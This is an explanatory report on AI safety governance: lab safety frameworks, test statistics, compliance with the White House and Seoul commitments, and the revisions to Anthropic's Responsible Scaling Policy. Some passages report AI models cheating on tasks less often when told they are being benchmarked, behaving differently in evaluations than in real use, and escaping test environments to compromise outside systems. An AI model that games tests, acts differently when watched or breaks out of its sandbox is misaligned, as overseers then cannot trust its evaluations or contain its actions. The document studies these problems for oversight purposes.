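# Publishing assumptions, proving limits and accepting correction: how AI labs, governments and militaries behave under pressure

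## What it means to publish assumptions, prove limits and accept correction

AI companies, governments and armed forces regularly assure the public that something dangerous is under control. Some of these assurances are wrong, and the people who gave them are seldom the first to look for the mistake. Three practices let outsiders find it before it causes a crisis. An institution publishes its assumptions when it publicly states the claims its safety argument depends on, so that an outsider could show that one is false. It proves a limit when it gives evidence that a system cannot or will not do something, or that nobody will use the system to do it. It accepts correction when it follows a set procedure that lets outsiders or employees challenge a claim and requires the institution to answer or change.

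Suppose a company is about to release an AI model, the program behind a chatbot, and says that the model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon. To publish its assumptions, the company states whom it counts as an amateur, what it counts as help, and which tests it used in place of a real attempt. To prove the limit, it runs those tests and reports the numbers. Its readiness to accept correction shows in how it responds when an outside biologist reports that the model took her students further than the tests suggested it would.

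### Where companies make such claims

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's was significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

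The evidence about a particular model appears in its system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the example, the framework sets a limit on how much help a model may give an amateur, and the system card has to show that the new model gives less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this is voluntary. A few jurisdictions, however, have begun to turn parts of it into law.

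### What makes an assumption checkable

The claim "cannot help an amateur" cannot yet be checked, because nobody can say what observation would refute it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists what a claim has to specify before a regulator relies on it: what is being inferred, the population, the setting, the time horizon and the decision it supports. The company might then write that people with a science degree and no laboratory training, working for eight weeks with this version of the model, complete a given set of laboratory tasks no more often than similar people who have only the internet. It would add that, because of this result, it will release the model without extra safeguards. An outsider could repeat that experiment and get a different result.

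Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, name three further assumptions behind any test of an existing model. The first is that the testers have thought of every relevant route to harm. The second is that the test task is a sound stand-in, so a model that fails it would also fail at the real thing. The third is that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability, including what a determined user could get from it. They want developers to publish and justify such a list, outside experts to review it, and development to stop if the justification is inadequate. They think a developer might be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, whose knowledge and methods testers can study, but they see no way to do so at present for an AI system acting on its own.

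Barnett and Thiergart concede a serious objection to publication, which is that a thorough list of routes to a weapon would be useful to someone who wants one. The company can show the sensitive parts only to selected reviewers, but the public must then trust those reviewers, so it matters who chose them and who pays them.

### What a system can do, tends to do and may do

The company's sentence could mean the model lacks the necessary knowledge, which is a limit on what it can do. It could mean the model has the knowledge but refuses to share it, which is a limit on what it tends to do. Or it could mean the company's terms forbid such use and the company closes the accounts of people who try, which is a limit on what the owner permits.

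Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and a user who gets round the refusal can get that knowledge. A usage limit, meaning a contract or policy term that forbids certain uses, lasts only as long as the owner wants it to, and outsiders need records of actual use to tell whether the owner enforces it. Companies also move between these claims. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. These companies no longer claim that their models cannot give such help, only that they will not, which is a respectable claim but needs different tests.

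Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the "cannot" version directly in a large trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet. The others also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off so that the trial measured ability with little interference from refusals. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

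The error bars on that result are too wide to prove a limit. With so few successes, the data fit anything from a large drop in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but the range was again wide and included no effect. The choice of task matters as much as the sample. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer, where access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A company that ran only the laboratory trial could therefore report no significant help from AI, even though the computer test found a significant gain.

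A developer also cannot assume that the result holds for later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Part of the apparent barrier was therefore a weakness of those particular models.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

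To test the "will not" version, the company sends the model 3,000 requests for help with a weapon, and the model refuses them all. If the model fails on a fraction p of such requests, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore fail at least once in at least 95% of such test runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety reviewers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

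For 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Expected failures equal the failure rate times the number of uses, a relation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to deployed models. At a million uses a day, the bound therefore allows 1,000 failures a day, though the true figure may be far lower, even zero. This calculation holds only if all million uses are of the kind tested. If the tests covered weapons requests, and one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, the same bound allows about one failure every ten days. That rate would be trivial if each failure were a misspelt address, but it may not be if each failure involves a weapon.

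In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a flawed model would pass red-teaming, which is testing by deliberate attack. The table shows the chance that a model produces no failures, for several true failure rates and numbers of independent tests.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
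| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | about 0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur audited has 2,100 items. Such sets are good evidence about common failures but close to useless for rare ones, including the catastrophic ones.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the tests are independent. Test writers usually produce many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. With 25 variants of each request and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction treats 3,000 tests as equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

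The sum also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known test sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests match what attackers send.

Another assumption is that the model behaves the same way when someone is testing it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's rate barely changed. The author spent a few days on this one task and calls the work tentative. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*,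 found a gap in the opposite direction, with six models doing worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, whether or not the description was accurate. The error can evidently run in either direction, so a developer cannot correct for it just by adding a safety margin.

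Running more tests is only part of the remedy. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each prompt was to draw out a bad answer, even when none appeared, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Kaur suggests using a better attack. Suppose a team of experts extracts dangerous help from nine in ten unsafe models and from one in ten acceptable ones. A single failed attempt then shifts the odds ninefold towards safety, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list would when the failure rate in question is 0.1%. But to know the team's success rate, the company has to test the team on a model that certainly has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost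 none report the result.

### What correction needs

The biologist who thinks the company is wrong needs four things: access, standing, a deadline and a consequence.

An outside checker needs usable test results and access to the model, ideally without its safeguards. In nine developer documents, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and tests. Outsiders have even less access to incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

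An outside critic has standing if the company has to answer her objection. An employee who raises the same objection also needs protection from dismissal. The company needs a deadline for answering because developers replace their models so often that a slow answer may concern a product no longer on sale. If the critic is right, the company must act on the objection, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or issuing a public retraction.

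Existing frameworks cover consequences better than they cover outsiders' right to demand answers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve address accountability, which METR describes as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. METR's nine common elements do not include a right for an outsider to demand an answer by a certain date, so the developer would usually decide for itself whether the conditions for halting have been met.

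### Competitive and military pressure

Competition gives a company more to lose by delaying a release, which makes it more tempting to accept weaker evidence of safety. Under Kaur's decision rule, a company should want 9,204 tests without a failure if it gives even odds to failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% and considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If a rival's launch makes delay ten times as bad, 4,602 tests are enough, although the model is just as dangerous as before. Companies can also argue that if a competitor's model already helps amateurs, another adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models pose. A competitor clause builds that argument into a safety framework by letting the developer weaken or strengthen its safeguards according to what rivals do. Each company that invokes such a clause gives the next one grounds to do the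 same.

Military pressure comes from a customer that may also be the government. A defence ministry might want a version of the model without refusals, or a contract without usage limits. It can offer a lot of money, threaten to withdraw it, and classify the records an outsider would need. It also has a better case for secrecy than any company, since an army that publishes the limits of its systems tells its enemy where they fail. This makes it very hard for an outsider to tell whether secrecy is protecting soldiers or hiding a mistake.

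### Four ways a promise can end

Suppose the company has promised to hold back any model that gives amateurs meaningful help, and pressure to release arrives. The promise can end in four ways:

- Kept at a cost: the tests find such help, or cannot rule it out, and the company delays the release and loses sales.
- Rewritten before it applied: the company raises the threshold or drops the promise while the model is still in testing, so that on paper it has broken nothing.
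- Broken: the promise is in force, the model crosses the threshold, and the company releases it anyway.
- Never tested: no model reaches the threshold, or keeping the promise costs nothing. If outsiders cannot find out whether the threshold was reached, the promise is untested as far as they can tell.

All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and a company ought to change its threshold if it learned from the laboratory trial that the threshold measured the wrong skill. The change looks like correction if the company publishes the evidence first and would have made the same change with no model waiting for release, but it looks like retreat if the new threshold is just above what the new model can do.

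Keeping a promise is weak evidence of commitment when the promise was easy to keep, because almost anyone would have kept it. If, for example, a committed company keeps its promises under pressure nine times in ten and an uncommitted one does so three times in ten, seeing a promise kept under pressure triples the odds that the company is committed. When promises are easy to keep, both kinds of company keep them nearly every time, so even a record of many years hardly changes the odds.

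## The 2023 White House commitments: scoring what companies did

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop and release AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies said they intended to follow them until laws on the same subjects came into force. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

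The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked compliance from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

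| Commitment | What the companies promised | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To test models by deliberate attack, using both staff and outsiders | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | To guard unreleased models against theft and leaks | 3 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
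| Watermarking | To help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | To publish capabilities, limitations, proper uses and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To study safety, protect privacy and protect children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to educate the public | 3 | 35% |

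The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. All 16 companies had described what their models can do, which also helps sell them, but none had done enough to help citizens understand the technology.

Early signatories did much better than late ones. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, although both had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, and averaged 74.4%. Inflection, the seventh, scored 36.7%, below the September average, which supports their explanation. Signing early therefore seems to matter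 less than being a large developer that has safety staff and publishes regularly.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored on two of the three questions, and Amazon and Google each scored on one. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section because the two count Palantir differently. The researchers gave Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Counting it as zero gives the lower figure. Without Palantir, the average is about 18%, and ten of the remaining fifteen companies score zero.

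### From a vague promise to a yes-or-no question

In the red-teaming commitment, the companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that would draw on independent experts for every major release. Almost any company could say that it had one. Wang and colleagues instead checked whether each company had publicly described a structured exercise, separate from its internal testing, in which outside experts attacked its models, and whether it had said what those experts did. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for individual flaws they report, was not enough.

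Eight of the 16 companies passed, including Anthropic, which had described its work with outside biosecurity experts. Adobe failed because it reported only its dealings with security researchers, including a bug bounty. Salesforce reported two external exercises but also failed, because it gave too little detail to show that they were organised tests. Scale AI and Stability AI passed by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Taking part in one event falls far short of testing every major release, so the question, though clearer than the promise, is easier to satisfy.

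Scoring still required judgement. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and they agreed on 75.6% of them. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The whole team then discussed and settled each disagreement, and published its reasons for every score so that others could contest them.

### Does silence count as failure?

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may have kept it without telling anyone. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons to stay quiet about how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. In their appendix, they give Amazon a zero for external red-teaming and say they found no relevant evidence, but a few lines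 later they note that Amazon reported using external red teams without publishing the results. That report alone would probably have failed their test anyway.

The objection does not apply to public reporting, because a company that stays silent has broken its promise. The average score there was 64%, so about a third of the expected material was missing. Only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that covered severe dangers. The objection is much stronger for model weights, but it does not excuse total silence. For each of the three questions, at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy it, so companies can evidently say something useful without showing thieves how to steal the weights. Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI described the system it uses to control staff access to weights.

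The scoring is also generous in places. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking, which gave Anthropic four of its 24 points. Palantir received seven of its 14 points for commitments about products it does not make. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

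The total can therefore understate or overstate what companies did. It is a better measure of how much an outsider could confirm, and by that standard the commitments were badly designed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each promise, for example six months after making it. They also want the reports to show what changed because of the promise, since a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same score as one that started because it had signed. At least one later agreement provides for outside checking. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that, under a White House accord, AI companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

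### Seoul, and a study that grades the promises

Sixteen companies made a second set of promises, to the British and South Korean governments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The Seoul commitments called for safety frameworks, which made compliance easier to check because outsiders can see whether a company has published one.

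The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that companies had fallen short of their commitments. More companies published frameworks later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve policies, but two of them belong to Nvidia and Magic, which were not among the original sixteen companies. By that count, at most ten of the sixteen had published a framework by December 2025, about nineteen months after promising one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none in June 2026.

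A published framework may commit the company that wrote it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. In an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, 0% on a criterion meant that the framework did not mention it and 100% meant exemplary treatment (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

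These numbers measure what companies put in writing. Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ, and a company could score well on a policy it ignores. The numbers also aren't comparable with the White House scores. Anthropic got 80% in the White House study, which measured whether it had taken some visible step towards each promise, and 34% in this one, which compared its written policy with the way a nuclear operator manages risk. The researchers say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

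A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Most of the easy gains are in governance, meaning who decides, who advises and who audits. There, a company that copied its best peers would score 75%, against a median of 20%. The equivalent figure for analysing risk is only 28%, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well. Companies without risk officers and auditors, however, have chosen not to appoint them, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

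The wording also makes it hard to hold companies to their frameworks. Most companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and such loose commitments are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

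### What the 2026 evidence adds

The White House scores are out of date because they describe the end of 2024, when OpenAI's flagship model was o1 and Anthropic's was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 for the latest edition of its index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering both practice and written policy. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

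In July 2026, WBUR's radio story *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) used this index to report that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The most important of these were promises to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Anthropic had pledged to pause alone but would now consider pausing depending on what its competitors do. This change drew the sharpest criticism, and one reviewer wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

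The 2024 scores could not have shown whether a company would drop its pledge to pause. The White House commitments dealt with testing, security and disclosure, and none of the 30 questions was about whether a company would hold back a dangerous model.

Some parts of the index are more reliable than others. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. The reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, so a different panel might well have given a B or a D instead of a C. The weakened pledges are firmer evidence, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave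 customers to add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published a framework two years after promising one in Seoul.

Whether a company answers the institute's survey also affects its grade. The institute sent the survey to every company to fill gaps in the public record, and the five that answered took the top five places. xAI had answered in previous editions but did not this time, and it fell from fourth to seventh. Its products have produced sexual images of real people, including minors, which would have lowered its grade anyway, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the missing answers.

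The index describes more testing than Wang and colleagues found, but with the same underlying weakness. The three leading companies have documented evaluations, outside testers and bug bounties. However, almost none of the nine companies gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had already been using a model broadly before external testing was complete. No company had run a controlled trial, like the laboratory study of novices and viruses, to measure how much its current flagship model helps people do harm.

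Companies disclose so little about how they protect model weights, the weakest area in the White House study, that the institute did not grade them on it. The institute looked instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

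## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework. The company has since replaced it eight times. In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current. The company used to promise that it would stop if it could not make a model safe enough, but now it promises to explain publicly why it is going ahead.

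### The original promise and its way out

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed the safeguards a model needed at each one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company committed to stop scaling, or to hold back new models, if its progress got ahead of its safeguards.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review for the AI governance institute GovAI, Anthropic stated in a footnote that it might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made this exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another leading developer, not necessarily a bad actor, had passed a capability threshold, or was about to,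 without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. In return, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

Smaller revisions eased the policy too. Version 2.0 raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It argued that the short interval made tests rushed and therefore worse. That may be true, but a three-day delay is little reason to extend the interval by three months.

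In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once cited much the same promise to a sceptic as proof that the policy could force a halt. In May 2025, version 2.2 stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It said the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and much less from the few employees capable of stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the stricter standard was about to apply.

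### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also stopped promising security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from its model weights, roughly Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, and instead recommended that standard for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

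The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections, including programs called classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and a channel for staff to report breaches. It added a public list of safety goals, regular risk reports and a few promises that depend on what competitors do.

The table uses the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to compare what the company now promises to do by itself with what it thinks every developer should do.

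| When AI systems can | Anthropic promises to | Every developer should |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, probably with RAND Level 4 security |
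| Sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Report the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Argue convincingly that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models' alignment and publish the findings with outside review | Make a convincing case that covers state-backed users, the models themselves and malicious insiders, up to the chief executive |

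Anthropic mostly promises to carry out activities, and recommends results rather than promising them. It can keep its promise about sabotage by describing the danger accurately, even if the danger is large. It says it expects to meet the recommended standard for sabotage and for known weapons, but does not guarantee that it will.

Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to publish an "affirmative case" if a model could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The case had to explain how the company had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue aims of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. Anthropic abolished the threshold in the rewrite two weeks later, which was awkward timing. In between,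 it voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so outsiders did get some of the analysis that the old rule would have required.

### How the reporting system works

Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it has met them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting round its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that would work at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty combined. It expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. A measurable goal with a deadline is much easier to check than most of the White House commitments were. But the goals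 are not binding, although Anthropic says it will try not to lower one merely because it cannot reach it. Anthropic also set this goal itself and judged for itself whether it had met it.

The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has released, and any internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier reports described. The report has to include:

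- the threats that Anthropic considered and how it chose them
- test results and other evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains, for each threat and overall
- whether the benefits justify that risk, and why
- changes since the last report, including missed goals and departures from the safeguards it had described.

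Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight numbered claims to argue that the company's models will not do catastrophic harm through misaligned goals. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that the company has thought of the relevant routes to harm, which is the first assumption that Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to publish. The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The best thing in the new system is that a critic who can refute one of the claims knows which part of the argument fails.

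Company experts draft the report, then colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the analysis is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the directors. Neither the board nor the trust normally has to approve it.

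An outside review is compulsory in two situations. The first is when the trust asks for one, which it can do at any time under a power it gained with version 3.2 in April 2026. The second is when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold, and the report is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Until Anthropic declares the threshold crossed, it can redact as much as it likes without triggering the second rule, though since July it has had to disclose that it made each redaction.

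Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They receive the report within a week of the board, with only legally required redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise the company freely but may not reveal confidential information.

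Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

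Employees therefore have standing and protection, but no fixed deadline for an answer. Outsiders have less. The biologist in the opening example could write to Anthropic, but the policy would not oblige anyone to reply. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic can publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

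### Marginal risk

The board and the trust must both approve a risk report if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models that together create a 1% chance of a catastrophe, and an attacker needs only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave the risk at 1%, because the attacker would use one of the other four.

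Anthropic's rules make this excuse more embarrassing to use, but they don't prevent it. The company must state the absolute risk of its models even if their marginal risk is small. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

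### When is AI research automated?

Anthropic worries most about AI that speeds up AI research, because every other danger could then arrive sooner. It will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, so that further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

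Doubled progress means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two years at that rate multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than 18-fold (2 × 9).

This is a high bar. If AI sped up only the work on algorithms while computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to make three years of progress in one, becoming 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81).

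Anthropic has rewritten this threshold repeatedly. It introduced one in version 2.0, split it in two in version 2.1 and merged the two in version 3.0. In version 3.1 it clarified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. In version 3.4 it decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps progress steady. Suppose effective scale would have grown threefold without AI tools, and the tools keep it growing ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace of progress, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend may well continue at the same speed, and it wants to catch a runaway acceleration. It concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

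### Why Anthropic will not promise to stop alone

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each party would gain if all held back but may lose by holding back alone. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If careful companies pause alone, Anthropic argues, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do research on the most advanced models or influence policy. One executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

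The table below shows the argument in its simplest form, with numbers invented for illustration. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to a careful company, and the second is its value to a rival. Both values include safety and commercial success.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Careful company continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

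Each company does best if both pause. But a company that pauses alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on whether it expects its rival to pause. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Pausing is better only if q is more than one half.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. It pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Without verification, q stays low, and both companies continue even though both would rather stop.

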